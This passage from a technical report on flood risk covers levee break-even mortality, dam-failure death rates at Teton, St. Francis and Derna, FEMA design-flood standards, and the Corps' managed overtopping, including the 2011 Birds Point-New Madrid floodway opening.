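| New Orleans formula, but 60% leave before the river flood and only 20% before the breach | 13 | 161 | 12 | 240 years |
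| Older rules, with a slow rise in the open and a fast rise behind the levee | 22 | 866 | 39 | 780 years |

The levee that fails once in 200 years passes in the first three rows but not in the last two. The last row is probably too pessimistic for a modern city with a storm warning, because the older rules overestimated the deaths in New Orleans. But a levee failure at night, with no hurricane to alert people, may be more like the 1953 flood, when the sea broke through at night and many people had no warning.

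A levee is more likely to reduce expected deaths if a breach floods the land only slightly deeper than the open river would. In the earlier example of a filling basin, the water reached 1.8 m from the open river and 3 m after a breach. Under the New Orleans formula, the breach is only 1.9 times as deadly, so a levee that halved the frequency of flooding would leave expected deaths roughly unchanged.

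### Warning at Teton and St. Francis

The same breach can kill hundreds of people or almost nobody, depending on when the people in its path learn about it. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019) describes a dam failure at each end of this range.

The 93 m high Teton Dam in Idaho failed on Saturday 5 June 1976, while its reservoir was filling for the first time. Shortly after 7 a.m., muddy water was flowing from the rock beside the dam. A large leak opened in its face at about 10:30, and the top collapsed at 11:57. People at the site saw the failure developing, and the order to evacuate went out 30 minutes to an hour before the breach had fully formed. A radio station broadcast from the dam, and leaders of the Mormon Church, to which most residents belonged, spread the warning. More than 30,000 people left.

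The flood took about half an hour to reach Wilford, 13.5 km downstream, where it swept away 120 of the 154 homes. Six people died there, about 1% of those at risk. In Rexburg, further down the valley, 0.02% died. Of the 11 people the disaster killed, six drowned, three had heart attacks and two died of gunshot wounds. Some of the victims had reached safety and gone back for their belongings.

St. Francis Dam, a 57 m concrete dam near Los Angeles, collapsed all at once at about midnight on 12 March 1928, and its reservoir emptied in less than 72 minutes. The dam keeper, who lived in the valley below, died with his family. Five minutes after the collapse, water up to 37 m deep reached a power station where 28 workers lived with their families. Only three people there survived. About 420 (14%) of the 3,000 people at risk along the river died, though some counts exceed 600.

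St. Francis was worse partly because people had no warning, but also because the water was more violent and people lived closer to the dam. A better comparison with Wilford is a construction camp 30 km below St. Francis, where 150 men were asleep in tents. Even at its fastest, the flood would have taken about an hour to get there, twice as long as the Teton flood took to reach Wilford. Someone tried to warn the camp but failed. The night watchman realised what was coming only as the water approached, and 84 of the men (56%) died. Tents offer less protection than houses, but an hour's notice would probably have saved most of the men.

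The Bureau of Reclamation describes other failures that show how little the size of the reservoir determines the number of deaths.

| Dam | Water released, million m³ | Warning | Deaths | Share of people at risk who died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teton, Idaho, 1976 | 296 | 30 to 60 minutes, midday | 11 | 1% in Wilford, 0.02% in Rexburg |
| St. Francis, California, 1928 | 47 | none near the dam, midnight | about 420 | 14% |
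| Quail Creek, Utah, 1989 | 31 | several hours, evening | 0 | 0% |
| Baldwin Hills, California, 1963 | up to 0.9 | nearly 2 hours, afternoon | 5 | 0.03% |
| Laurel Run, Pennsylvania, 1977 | 0.6 | none, 2:35 a.m. | 41 | 27% |

The Laurel Run Dam failure released about 1/500 as much water as the Teton Dam failure but killed almost four times as many people. The flood came at night, in heavy rain, down a narrow valley where most residents were asleep.

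A warning can fail at several points. Somebody has to notice the problem, and an official has to decide that it is serious enough to order people out, knowing that a false alarm will reduce public trust. The order then has to reach the emergency services and, through them, every household, and people have to believe it. When the Machhu II dam in India failed in 1979, killing as many as 10,000 people, some had stayed at home despite a warning because they lived above the highest flood of their lifetimes. Past floods are a poor guide to the flood that follows when a dam or levee fails. Dam owners write emergency plans partly to settle decisions about warning and evacuation in advance.

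### Rates from sixty past floods

The Bureau of Reclamation estimates deaths from a possible dam failure mainly with its own Reclamation Consequence Estimating Methodology. The method relies on 60 dam failures and other floods, which supply 79 data points because one flood can provide separate figures for several towns. Analysts calculate the depth-velocity product where people live and judge how much warning they would get, then read a fatality rate from curves drawn through the data. Smith and Rahman reproduce the two charts, one for little or no warning and one for adequate warning, with cases of partial warning plotted on both.

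The method doesn't define exactly how much warning is adequate, so a team has to use judgment in choosing a fatality rate, justify the choice and record the main uncertainties. The bureau's previous method, used from 1999 to 2014, sorted floods into a few broad categories, so a small change in estimated severity could shift the rate abruptly. The rate on the new curves changes gradually with the water's depth and speed. Smith and Rahman also report advice against using the 1999 method for natural floods, since its data came largely from dam failures. The break-even example extrapolates from breaches to open rivers, so it calls for the same caution.

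The bureau calculates its death rates by dividing deaths by all the people who were at risk before anyone left, while Jonkman's New Orleans rates divide them by the people who were still there when the water came. The 1% rate at Wilford therefore already accounts for the evacuation. An analyst who multiplied it by the number of people left behind would count the evacuation twice and predict far too few deaths.

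The Army Corps of Engineers uses a model called HEC-LifeSim, which simulates people as they receive warnings, drive away and encounter the water. It assigns people caught in the flood to a high-hazard or low-hazard zone, each with a fatality rate based on past floods. In an earlier version that Smith and Rahman describe, the average fatality rates were 91% where the water destroyed people's shelter, 12% where it partly damaged the shelter and 0.02% where people were safe.

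Such simulations count only people whom the flood kills directly, through drowning or a collapsing building. They would leave out five of the 11 deaths at Teton and everybody who died in New Orleans hospitals for lack of care. A complete estimate of the harm from a failure needs to estimate these deaths separately.

### How much one city's failures can differ

Estimates of deaths are so uncertain that the Bureau of Reclamation advises analysts to give decision-makers a range or, preferably, a graph of how likely each death toll is. The uncertainty comes from not knowing the true fatality rate or which failure will happen.

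Miller and colleagues studied this second source of uncertainty in central New Orleans, where about 221,000 people lived in 2010. They simulated six ways the rebuilt defences could fail, assumed that 90% of residents would leave beforehand, and applied the mortality rules from Katrina to the rest.

| Failure | Yearly chance | People exposed | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River levee breaks in a river flood | 1 in 1,000 | 22,000 | 450 | 2.0% |
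| Several breaches along the lake and a shipping canal | 1 in 5,000 | 22,000 | 280 | 1.3% |
| Lake levee breaks at West End | 1 in 300 | 17,000 | 170 | 0.9% |
| Lake levee breaks at Bayou St. John | 1 in 300 | 20,000 | 167 | 0.8% |
| River levee breaks in a storm surge | 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 150 | 0.8% |
| Shipping canal levee breaks after a barrier gate fails to close | 1 in 500 | 13,000 | 55 | 0.4% |

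The summary range is about 100 to nearly 500 deaths, although the estimate for the canal failure is only 55. The deadliest failure kills eight times as many people as the mildest, in the same city with the same evacuation rate. Part of the gap comes from the larger area that floods, but mortality among the people exposed is also five times higher. A river flood can last for weeks, while a hurricane surge lasts for hours, so river water has time to fill the low ground to more than 5 m in places. The most likely failures, along the lake, are in the middle of the range, so planning only for them would mean preparing for fewer than half the deaths in the worst case.

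The final width of the breach made little difference to these estimates, because the water inside eventually rose to the level outside. Raising the evacuation rate from 90% to 95%, however, would halve both the number of people exposed and the number of deaths in every scenario.

Weighting each failure by its likelihood gives an average of about two deaths a year. As an illustration, Miller and colleagues compared the cost of two ways to lower that number. Strengthening the hurricane defences so that they failed only once in 500 years would cut it by 62% for about $2 billion. Raising the evacuation rate to 95% would cut it by 50% for about $34 million, but would do almost nothing to protect buildings.

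## Planning for floods larger than a dam was built for

Moving people out of a flood's path costs far less than rebuilding the defences, but officials have to know in advance whom to move and how far. Dam planners work this out by studying what would happen if the dam failed. This is important because a failing dam can release a bigger flood than the river could produce by itself.

### Why a failed dam can outdo the river

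A natural flood rises only as fast as rain runs off the land upstream, which usually takes hours or days. A reservoir may hold the runoff of many storms, and a breach lets it out all at once. If the flow rises steadily to a peak and then falls steadily to nothing, the peak is

Q = 2V / T

where V is the volume of water and T is the time it takes to pass. If 20 million cubic metres drain from a reservoir in one hour, the flow peaks at about 11,000 cubic metres per second. The same amount of water in a natural flood lasting 12 hours peaks at about 930.

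A dam also holds water much higher than a levee does. With a head of 40 m, the weir formula gives about 430 cubic metres per second through each metre of a breach, nearly 50 times the flow from the 3 m head in the levee example. The flow drops as the reservoir empties.

The peak flow from a failed dam can be much larger than any possible natural flood, according to *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013), guidance from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. While it stands, the same dam lowers the peak of most floods by storing part of the water and releasing it later.

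### Sorting dams by what their failure would do

Planning starts with the harm a dam's failure would cause, regardless of how likely failure is. FEMA recommends sorting dams into three classes of hazard potential. The hazard potential is high if failure or misoperation would probably kill at least one person. It is significant if deaths are unlikely but the water could cause economic loss, damage the environment or cut off essential services. It is low if the losses would be small and fall mostly on the owner.

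A dam's hazard potential class depends on the harm its failure would cause, regardless of the dam's condition, so even a sound dam above a town has high hazard potential. People who hear that they live below a "high hazard" dam may wrongly conclude that it is about to break.

Some agencies have also classified dams by height or storage. FEMA recommends against using size to choose a design flood, because size-based rules could set weaker requirements for a small dam above a crowded valley than for a huge one in empty country. The small Laurel Run Dam, whose failure killed 41 people, would be an example. If one dam's collapse could bring down another below it, FEMA's guidance puts the upper dam in at least the same class as the lower one.

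### The flood a dam must pass safely

The class determines the inflow design flood, which is the flood entering the reservoir that engineers use to size the spillway and set the dam's height. In FEMA's simplest method, engineers look up the design flood in a table.

| Hazard potential | Prescribed inflow design flood | Lowest flood FEMA recommends after further study |
|---|---|---|
| High | Probable maximum flood | 500-year flood |
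| Significant | 1,000-year flood | 100-year flood |
| Low | 100-year flood, or a smaller one with good reasons | no fixed minimum |

The probable maximum flood is the flood that would follow the heaviest rain physically possible over a dam's catchment, the land that drains to it. To estimate that rain, meteorologists take the worst storms on record in places with a similar climate and calculate how much rain they would drop on the catchment if the air held as much moisture as it could there. A runoff model then converts the rain into a flood. The regional rainfall estimates that most engineers use tend to be high, and studies of single catchments often give figures 5 to 25% lower. But FEMA cites climate models that imply climate change will increase the maximum rainfall by about 10% every few decades, though it considers the effect too uncertain to build into the standard.

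Engineers use the 1,000-year flood as a benchmark because they generally regard it as the rarest flood they can credibly estimate from ordinary records of rain and river flow.

The probable maximum flood has no single probability, because a storm of that kind is more likely in some parts of the country than in others. FEMA therefore recommends that agencies stop using design floods such as "50% of the probable maximum flood", which give different degrees of safety in different places. There is also an older dispute about whether the full standard is worth its cost. Federal guidelines in 1979 called for dams whose failure could cause deaths or major damage to be designed for a flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded. Some engineers and owners argued that this drew money away from preventing more likely causes of failure.

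### How much harm a failure adds

An owner who cannot justify the cost of passing the probable maximum flood can run an incremental consequence analysis. Engineers simulate the same flood twice, once with the dam failing and once with it holding, and compare the depth, speed and harm downstream. They start with the probable maximum flood. If failure would add no deaths or significant damage, they try smaller floods until they reach one in which it would. The inflow design flood is the flood above which failure adds negligible harm.

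Suppose a low dam stands above a village where 1,000 people are at home in every flood. The depths in the next table are hypothetical, and the death estimates come from Jonkman's New Orleans formula.

| Flood | Depth if dam holds | Depth if dam fails | Deaths if dam holds | Deaths if dam fails | Added deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year | 0 m | 1.5 m | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 500-year | 0.5 m | 2.0 m | 2 | 12 | 10 |
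| 1,000-year | 1.2 m | 2.2 m | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| 10,000-year | 2.6 m | 3.0 m | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| Probable maximum | 4.5 m | 4.5 m | 32 | 32 | 0 |

In the biggest floods, the river below a low dam rises until it is nearly level with the reservoir, so little head is left to drive water through a breach. The reservoir's water is also a small share of the total coming down the valley. Failure adds nothing to the consequences of the probable maximum flood, but it affects three more people in the 10,000-year flood. The inflow design flood therefore lies between the two, and engineers would model more floods to find it.

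The result depends on what counts as negligible, which FEMA acknowledges is much debated. It also depends on rough estimates. If the formula's mortality estimate is wrong by as much as Jonkman thought possible, the three added deaths in the 10,000-year flood could be as few as two or as many as nine. The example also assumes that nobody leaves, although a flood of that size would make many people leave before the dam failed.

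Like incremental risk, the analysis does not compare the valley with how it would be without a dam. FEMA advises against that comparison, partly because people may have settled on land they would have avoided without a dam. Leaving it out makes sense for an owner deciding how large a spillway to build, since the dam already exists and people live below it.

### When the flood is already deadly

Someone in the village could object that, under this method, the dam may collapse in a flood that kills 32 people and the analysis will record the added harm as zero. The objection is partly right, because a planner who reported only the zero would hide the 32 deaths and make the dam look safe.

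A larger spillway would not save those 32 people, however, because the flood would kill them whether or not the dam failed. Warning, evacuation or moving homes could save them, but an official will consider these measures only after seeing the total. The two figures measure different things, so a planner should report both, as the Corps has committed to do. For the 10,000-year flood, the planner would report 20 deaths in total, three of them caused by the failure.

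FEMA's minimum design floods give some further protection. On a large river, the failure of a low dam during the 100-year flood may add no measurable harm because the flood already fills the valley. Incremental analysis alone would then allow the owner to design for that flood, which has about a 40% chance of being exceeded at least once in 50 years. If a failure would probably kill people, for example on a dry day, the dam has high hazard potential and FEMA recommends designing it for at least the 500-year flood. This cuts that 50-year chance to about 10%.

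The minimum also guards against mistakes in the comparison. Two simulated floods may reach the same final depth even though one rises slowly and the other arrives as a wall of water. People waiting upstairs could survive the slow flood but might not survive the sudden one. An analyst looking only at the final depth would count no added deaths.

### How a larger dam can increase the risk

FEMA warns that enlarging a dam to meet a prescribed standard can increase the risk to the public. Raising the crest lets the reservoir store more of an extreme flood, which makes overtopping less likely, but if the dam fails with the reservoir full, it releases a larger wave. By the weir formula, raising the water behind a dam from 20 m to 25 m increases the flow through each metre of a full-depth breach by 40%. In a V-shaped valley with an evenly sloping floor, the same rise nearly doubles the volume of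 water. The break-even rule from the previous section can be used to determine whether the higher dam reduces expected deaths.

A wider or lower spillway avoids the larger wave but lets more water through in ordinary floods. People near the river may then be flooded more often to make the dam safer in an extreme flood that might never come.

A spillway with gates can pass more water than an open one of the same length, and operators can use the gates to lower the reservoir before a storm. But the gates can jam, and operators may not be able to reach the dam during a major flood. Where a river peaks within a few hours of the rain, FEMA considers an open spillway more reliable, particularly at a dam with high hazard potential.

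A larger spillway doesn't protect a dam from seepage or earthquakes. FEMA therefore advises owners to weigh flood improvements against all the other ways a dam could fail, so that the work doesn't create a false sense of safety.

### Mapping the breach

A dam may fail whatever design flood its owner chooses, so engineers map where the water would go. In its guidelines on inundation mapping, FEMA (2013) distinguishes fair-weather failures from failures during a flood.

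A fair-weather breach happens while the river is low. It usually floods less ground than a breach during a flood, but nobody downstream has a reason to expect it. The valley would otherwise have stayed dry, so all of the harm counts as incremental. If the example dam failed on a clear day and put 1.2 m of water into the village, the formula would give six deaths. The choice of inflow design flood does not affect this case.

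A dam that fails during a flood usually has a fuller reservoir than one that fails in fair weather, and its water adds to a river that has already left its banks. This flooding reaches the furthest, but heavy rain has put people on alert and some have left. Planners need a map of the flood failure to find the outer limit of the evacuation, and a map of the fair-weather failure to find the people who would have to leave with no notice.

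FEMA's mapping guidelines also cover sequential failure, in which one dam's collapse destroys the next. They recommend which time intervals to show on the map, because a street that floods in ten minutes needs a different plan from one that floods in three hours. Emergency managers use the maps to plan responses, though security concerns can limit who else sees them.

### The emergency action plan

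The owner uses the maps to write an emergency action plan, which sets out what staff will do when something goes wrong. US state programmes reported 173 dam failures between January 2005 and June 2013, according to FEMA's *Dam Incident Planning Guide* (2019). They also reported 587 near-failures, in which the dam would probably have failed without intervention. Intervention therefore probably prevented more than three-quarters of the failures that these programmes would otherwise have recorded.

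The World Bank prepared *Breaking Point* (2026), a report on the Derna disaster, with UNESCO, the Netherlands and the International Commission on Large Dams. The report describes five parts of emergency planning. The dam's owner identifies threats that would need immediate action and maps the damage a failure could do. A response plan covers public information, alarms and evacuation routes. A chart shows who makes decisions and who calls whom, and everybody on it trains for their role.

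A dam owner's plan is of little use to a town that has never read it. FEMA advises communities to write their own plans alongside the owner's, and to agree beforehand when operators will call emergency managers and how they will decide together on public warnings. Planners should divide the area into zones so that officials can evacuate only the people in danger, and should check that no evacuation shelter is in the path of the water.

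Some people may be safer on a nearby hill than on a jammed road. FEMA also suggests moving to the upper floors of a building if it can survive the flood. To judge whether it can, a planner needs a map that shows the water's speed as well as its depth.

### Derna with and without its dams

Derna, in eastern Libya, lies at the mouth of Wadi Derna, a valley that is dry for most of the year. In the 1970s engineers built two rock and clay dams in the valley, mainly to protect the city from floods. Abu Mansour, 73 m high, could hold more than 20 million cubic metres of water. The smaller Derna Dam stood about 11 km downstream, just above the city. On the night of 10 September 2023 Storm Daniel filled both reservoirs, and both dams collapsed.

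The designers of Derna's two dams meant them to withstand a 1,000-year flood, but had few records to work from. In the 1970s they estimated the volume of such a flood at 14 million cubic metres, which the Abu Mansour dam could have held. By 2003 the estimate had risen to 67 million. Armon, Shmilovitz and Dente (2025), in *Anatomy of a foreseeable disaster*, calculated that Storm Daniel produced a flood of about 39 million. The spillway at Abu Mansour, a vertical shaft with a bell-shaped mouth, could carry only about a seventh of that flood's peak flow. Neither dam had an emergency spillway.

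The storm was probably less rare than the flood the dams were supposed to survive. Armon and colleagues estimate that a flood of this volume comes once every 30 to 50 years, while the World Bank estimates that such rain falls once every 200 to 500 years. The estimates differ because satellites and rain gauges gave very different readings, and no instrument measured the river.

Armon and colleagues then simulated the same storm over the same city, once with the Abu Mansour dam breaking and once with no dams in the valley. FEMA's method does not include this comparison.

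With the collapse, the flow just above the city peaked at about 12,400 cubic metres per second, eight times the peak without dams. The flooded area within the city was 67% larger, and in most of it the water was 2 to 5 m deeper. The same team's earlier summary, *The September 2023 flood in Derna, Libya* (Dente, Armon and Shmilovitz, 2024), put the increase in the populated flooded area at 40%.

The largest difference was in destructive force. Armon and colleagues measured this by stream power, the energy that moving water expends each second on each square metre of ground. Most of the buildings the flood destroyed had faced more than 1,000 watts per square metre. In the simulated collapse, about 40% of the flooded area exceeded that level, compared with less than 5% without dams. Almost 20 times as many buildings stood in water of that force as without dams, while the number in weaker water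 was about the same.

The 20-fold figure is less certain than the direction of the result. The team had no river gauge, so it set the model to match eyewitness accounts of when the reservoir filled. It also left out the lower dam and took the 1,000-watt threshold from damage in the same flood. The simulated flood did reach 912 of the 1,015 buildings that satellite images showed as destroyed, which is some evidence that the model put the water in roughly the right places.

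The difference is smaller in the World Bank's figures. Its experts estimated from traces left by the water that the wave from Abu Mansour carried about 7,000 cubic metres per second. Their model of the valley without dams gives a peak of 1,450 for 200 mm of rain, so the collapse multiplied the flow by nearly five. For 330 mm, the heaviest rain they modelled, the peak is 2,800. The city's drainage channel could carry about 1,000, so Derna would probably have flooded without the dams too, but much less violently.

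This comparison covers a single storm. The World Bank thinks the dams probably protected the city many times between 1977 and 2023. In 1986, for example, about 13 million cubic metres of water reached the dams in one storm. Neither study estimates how many people would have died in the natural floods, so they can't show whether the dams prevented more deaths over those 46 years than they caused in one night.

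Nobody knows exactly how many people died. Libyan prosecutors had registered 4,540 deaths in Derna by January 2024, according to *Libya floods investigation puts Derna death toll at 4,540* (Naar, 2024). Amnesty International's *Libya ensure full investigations into responsibility of powerful military and political actors* (2024) gives at least 4,352, and Human Rights Watch's *Libya slow flood recovery failing displaced survivors* (2024) cites a United Nations count of at least 5,923. Some totals cover a wider area, such as the 5,898 in *Assessing flash flood erosion following storm Daniel in Libya*, which includes other towns along the coast.

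The highest figures are about twice as large. Within days of the flood, PBS carried a Libyan Red Crescent estimate of 11,300 dead and 10,100 missing. *Aging dams, political instability, poor human decisions and climate change* (Shirzaei, Vahedifard and Sadhasivam, 2025) gives more than 11,000 deaths, and *Case Study* (Bennett, 2025) gives roughly 12,000. But Libya's first official count of the missing was 3,297 people, according to The New Arab's *Nearly 3,300 still missing after Derna disaster as Libya concludes DNA analysis* (2025). Adding these to the registered deaths gives about 7,800, if no one appears on both lists. Families who died together may have had no one left to report them. Across the full range of estimates, the flood killed about 4% to 10% of the city's 120,000 people.

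Because the two dams failed separately, people may also have taken the first, smaller peak for the whole flood and been unprepared for the second. The World Bank thinks the lower dam gave way at about 11 p.m. and Abu Mansour at about 2:40 a.m., which sent two waves through the city. In *Investigation of dam failures during Storm Daniel in Derna, Libya*, Stavropoulou (2026) found a similar pattern in the worst of five simulations, but with only half an hour between the failures.

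Most people had stayed at home. One resident told interviewers that they had expected, at worst, water on the first floor. That might have been a reasonable guess for a natural flood, but the wave from Abu Mansour swept whole buildings away, so people could not escape it by going upstairs.

The authorities had time to act before the dams failed. Human Rights Watch reports that forecasters warned of floods up to three days before the storm, but Amnesty International found that both of Libya's rival authorities failed to warn the public adequately. Witnesses at Abu Mansour said the reservoir was dry at sunset, began to fill quickly at about 8 p.m. and overflowed by 2 a.m. The World Bank concluded that once the dams broke, the waves moved too fast for anyone to evacuate the city. Because engineers had known for decades that both dams were in poor condition, the authorities could have set up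 an alarm to go off when the reservoir reached a critical level, hours before the collapse.

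## Choosing where and how a levee gives way

People who live below a dam know where the water will come from if it fails. A levee may be many kilometres long, and if its top is level with the flood along its whole length, water could come over it almost anywhere. Engineers can choose the place in advance by leaving one stretch lower than the rest, beside land where a flood will do the least harm. They call this "managed overtopping", and they call the extra height of the rest of the levee "superiority".

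Managed overtopping is based on the assumption that a flood larger than the levee was built for will come one day. In *Overtopping of Flood Control Levees and Floodwalls*, Smith and Munsey (1986), two hydraulic engineers at the Corps, put the chance that a levee built for the 100-year flood meets a larger one within a century at 63%. For a levee built for the 500-year flood, the chance is still 18%.

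### Most overtopped levees do not breach

Azhar, Vahedifard and AghaKouchak, using U.S. Army Corps of Engineers records, report in *Regional Data-Driven Modeling of Levee Failure Due to Overtopping* that roughly 500 Corps levee systems have overtopped and only about one in five of those breached. The Corps's *Levee Portfolio Report* (2018) puts the whole portfolio at about 2,220 systems, so more than a fifth have overtopped. The count doesn't include how deep the water was or how long it flowed, and many of the levees that held may have faced only a brief, shallow overflow.

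Azhar and colleagues use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to 185 overtopping incidents on Corps levees. The formula estimates the chance of a breach from the depth and duration of the overflow, the levee's resistance to erosion, who built the levee, and how long the river was up against the levee before overtopping it. The table applies the formula to a locally built levee that the river has been up against for less than three days.

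| Water flowing over the top | Low erosion resistance | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 cm deep, for under 6 hours | 72% | 31% | 5% |
| Over 30 cm deep, for under 6 hours | 90% | 61% | 15% |
| Under 15 cm deep, for over 24 hours | 94% | 74% | 24% |
| Over 30 cm deep, for over 24 hours | 98% | 91% | 53% |

Most of these figures are far above the one in five in the Corps's count, partly because federally built levees do better. In the first row, a federal levee with low erosion resistance has a 45% chance of breaching instead of 72%. In tests, the formula correctly identified whether a levee breached about 81% of the time, so a single percentage is only a rough guide. Designers can still use the pattern to choose a tough surface for the low stretch and make it long enough to keep the water shallow.

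### Designing the low stretch

*Managed Overtopping of Levee Systems* (2019), a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers technical bulletin, suggests places for the first overflow, including a golf course, an oxbow lake (a cut-off bend of the river) and the least developed part of the protected land. Another is the downstream end of the levee, where the river is lower.

In a project Smith and Munsey describe, the engineers calculated that a flood 2 feet above the design level downstream would be 10 feet above it upstream. If they had built the levee a uniform 3 feet above the design level, water would have come over the upstream end, rushed through the town, filled the protected area "like a bathtub" and run out over the downstream levee from the inside.

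To avoid this, engineers calculate the river's surface along the whole levee for larger and larger floods, until one just reaches the top of the stretch they have chosen. Wherever that flood would also overtop the levee elsewhere, they raise the levee above the flood's surface and add some extra height, called superiority. Smith and Munsey advise making the change in height gradual, because sudden steps would worry residents and a slope lets the overtopping spread gradually as the river rises.

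The same method works for two levees on opposite banks. If the levee protecting farmland is lower than the one protecting a city, the farmland floods first, and the water that spills onto it no longer raises the river beside the city.

Designers next choose the length of the low stretch. Suppose it has to carry 140 cubic metres of water a second. The weir formula gives a depth of about 30 cm over a 500 m stretch and 12 cm over a 2 km stretch, where a quarter as much water crosses each metre. The Corps recommends a maximum flow per foot for each kind of surface. If the calculated flow is higher, designers lengthen the stretch or toughen the surface and calculate again.

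Armouring is the usual way to toughen a levee against overtopping. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' draft manual *Evaluation, Design, and Construction of Levees* (2023) lists options including rock, concrete paving and turf held in place by reinforcing mats. Sand levees erode much faster than clay ones when water flows over them. Grass helps up to a point, depending on the soil beneath it. For sloping channels lined with Bermuda grass, the manual allows water speeds of up to 1.8 m/s on erosion-resistant soil but only 0.9 m/s on easily eroded soil. FEMA promotes similar armouring for dams, as an alternative to a larger spillway.

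A low stretch also gives people more time to leave. Suppose it is 500 m long and 30 cm below the rest of the levee, and the river rises 15 cm an hour, as in the earlier example. Water will flow over it for two hours before it comes over anywhere else. In that time about 400,000 cubic metres will get in, enough to cover the 2 square kilometre basin to an average depth of 20 cm. The 100 m breach put 1.6 m of water into the same basin in one hour. In the Tuanzhou simulation, one hour's warning was enough for everybody to leave.

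### Letting more water through

A notch or spillway with a hard sill admits only the water above the sill, and the flow stops when the river drops below it. This limits the damage, but the sill may not let enough water out of a large river to protect towns downstream. A gap with 3 m of head passes about 32 times as much water per metre of width as a sill with 30 cm of head.

Engineers can get the larger flow from a fuse plug, a section of levee built to wash away before the rest. They can also blow up a section when they decide the river is too high. Either way, the opening resembles an accidental breach, except that someone has chosen its location. Water may keep flowing through it until the river falls below the bottom of the gap.

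The best-known American example is the Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway, a strip of Missouri farmland across the Mississippi from Cairo, Illinois, where the Ohio joins the Mississippi. *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), a Corps paper, traces its origin to a dispute in the 1920s about how to protect Cairo, which then had more than 15,000 people. The Mississippi River Commission wanted to raise the levees. Edgar Jadwin, the Corps's Chief of Engineers, rejected that plan, largely because of its cost, and believed a floodway would be cheaper and less dangerous.

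Jadwin planned to lower eleven miles of the river levee and build a second one 3 to 10 miles behind it, so that the land between them would hold the overflow. The floodway covers about 200 square miles (520 square kilometres) and has a 1,500-foot gap at its downstream end, according to the Corps's *Public Notice*. ProPublica reports that Corps guidelines allow officials to open the floodway when the Ohio reaches 58 feet on the Cairo gauge and the Lower Mississippi levees are at risk of failing.

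### What the floodway flooded and what it spared

By the end of April 2011 the river was close to that point. St. Louis Public Radio reported that officials had evacuated Cairo, where sinkholes were opening on Main Street. The station also reported that seeping water was carrying soil to the surface in sand boils, which showed that the levees were weakening. Missouri's attorney general unsuccessfully appealed to the US Supreme Court to stop the Corps from opening the floodway.

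At 10:03 p.m. on 2 May, the Corps set off explosives along the levee. The blast opened a gap 11,000 feet (3.4 km) long, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Flood of 2011 anniversary*. The Ohio near Cairo fell by almost half a foot (15 cm) in the first hour, according to the US Geological Survey's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*. Crews later blasted two more openings.

The benefit reached well beyond Cairo. Defense Media Network reported that over three days the floodway cut the forecast crest near Hickman, Kentucky, by 3.8 feet (1.2 m) and kept the river from overtopping federal levees around towns in four states. These claims depend on a forecast of what the river would have done otherwise, although the measured drop at Cairo shows that the opening did lower the water. The Corps estimated that its levees and floodwalls prevented $234 billion of damage in that flood, according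 to KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013), but that figure covers the whole system, not just this floodway.

The water covered about 130,000 acres of farmland, where about 50 families lived. In AgWeb's *Birds Point Levee*, one farmer said that water poured through the hole for six weeks. It left sand up to 9 feet deep on 250 acres of his land and destroyed his house, workshop and grain bins. Reports differ on when the land dried out. Satellite images in NASA's *Floodwaters Retreat from Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011) show that most of the water had gone by 4 June, but St. Louis Public Radio's *Will record flood of 11 lead to changes in Mississippi River management* (2011) reported many acres still under water ten days later.

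Opening a levee with explosives also requires somebody to give the order in time. ProPublica's reconstruction of that week found that delays and indecision led to millions of dollars in avoidable damage. A low stretch or a fuse plug works without an order, but it cannot adjust to anything its designers did not foresee.

### Objections

The farmer thought the Corps should have "let things go natural and left the levee alone". He had real losses and a grievance about crop insurance, which covers natural disasters but might not cover a deliberate breach. But the river was already running between levees, so leaving them alone would not have produced a natural flood. If the forecasts were right, the likely alternative was an unplanned breach somewhere else, perhaps beside a town.

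That argument justifies choosing the place where flooding does the least harm, but not leaving the people there to bear the losses. The Corps's 2019 bulletin recommends mapping the land that a low stretch will flood. The map can then define a formal easement, a legal right to flood that land, which the authorities acquire beforehand. In July 2025, according to the legal blog The Levee Was Dry, the Corps's director of civil works issued new guidance on how to analyse flooding that a project itself causes.

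A low stretch also lets in some floods that a level levee would have held. Smith and Munsey call this a "logical paradox". Engineers add height above the design flood in case their estimates are wrong, and lowering a stretch removes some of that margin.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much milder the flood becomes. In the break-even example's town of 10,000 people, a breach that let in 3 m of water would kill about 201 people under the New Orleans formula, whereas 0.5 m of water from a low stretch would kill about 16. The low stretch could therefore overtop about 12 times as often as a level levee breached without killing more people on average. However, the formula is unreliable for shallow water, and frequent shallow floods still ruin homes. The calculation also assumes that the low stretch doesn't breach when water flows over it.

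A large enough flood can overwhelm the whole arrangement. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers assumes that the system has reached its limit once the river passes the top of the higher sections. Water already inside then acts as a cushion against a breach, but the 20 cm in the example above would give very little protection. At 140 cubic metres a second, the basin would take about seven hours to fill to 1.8 m, and by then every home would be flooded anyway. Designers who want more protection from the water inside have to accept deeper planned flooding.

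People may also undo the design in an emergency. Volunteers who see water coming over the low stretch will want to pile sandbags on it, which would push the overflow elsewhere. Under the draft manual, engineers should assess emergency raises before anyone makes them, especially on levees with superiority.

Finally, the empty land may not stay empty. *Emergency Preparedness Guidelines for Levees* notes that many American levees were built more than 50 years ago to protect crops, and that housing and businesses have since gone up behind them. If the same happened beside a low stretch, the first water would flow into a neighbourhood. This is why the Corps's advice since 1986 has included buying land or development rights as part of the project.

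### What replaced the 2019 bulletin

The bulletin expired on 24 April 2021, after its two-year term, and the Corps has not issued another on managed overtopping. The Whole Building Design Guide, which hosts these bulletins, listed none on the subject as of June 2026. The Corps had planned to move the content into a permanent manual. The 2023 draft defines superiority and gives an example, in which the upstream end of a levee is a foot higher than the downstream end, but the Corps marked the draft as not finalised. One standards index still lists the Corps' *Design and Construction of Levees* (2000) as the current edition.

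In the meantime, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' interim bulletin on risk-informed design for dams and levees, revised in August 2025, remains in force. The Corps' *Notice of Availability of the Draft National Levee Safety Guidelines* (2024) announced draft national best practices that the Corps and FEMA published for comment. An independent review of the guidelines never appeared. The National Academies' *Review of the National Levee Safety Guidelines* records that the Corps told the Academies to stop work in March 2025.

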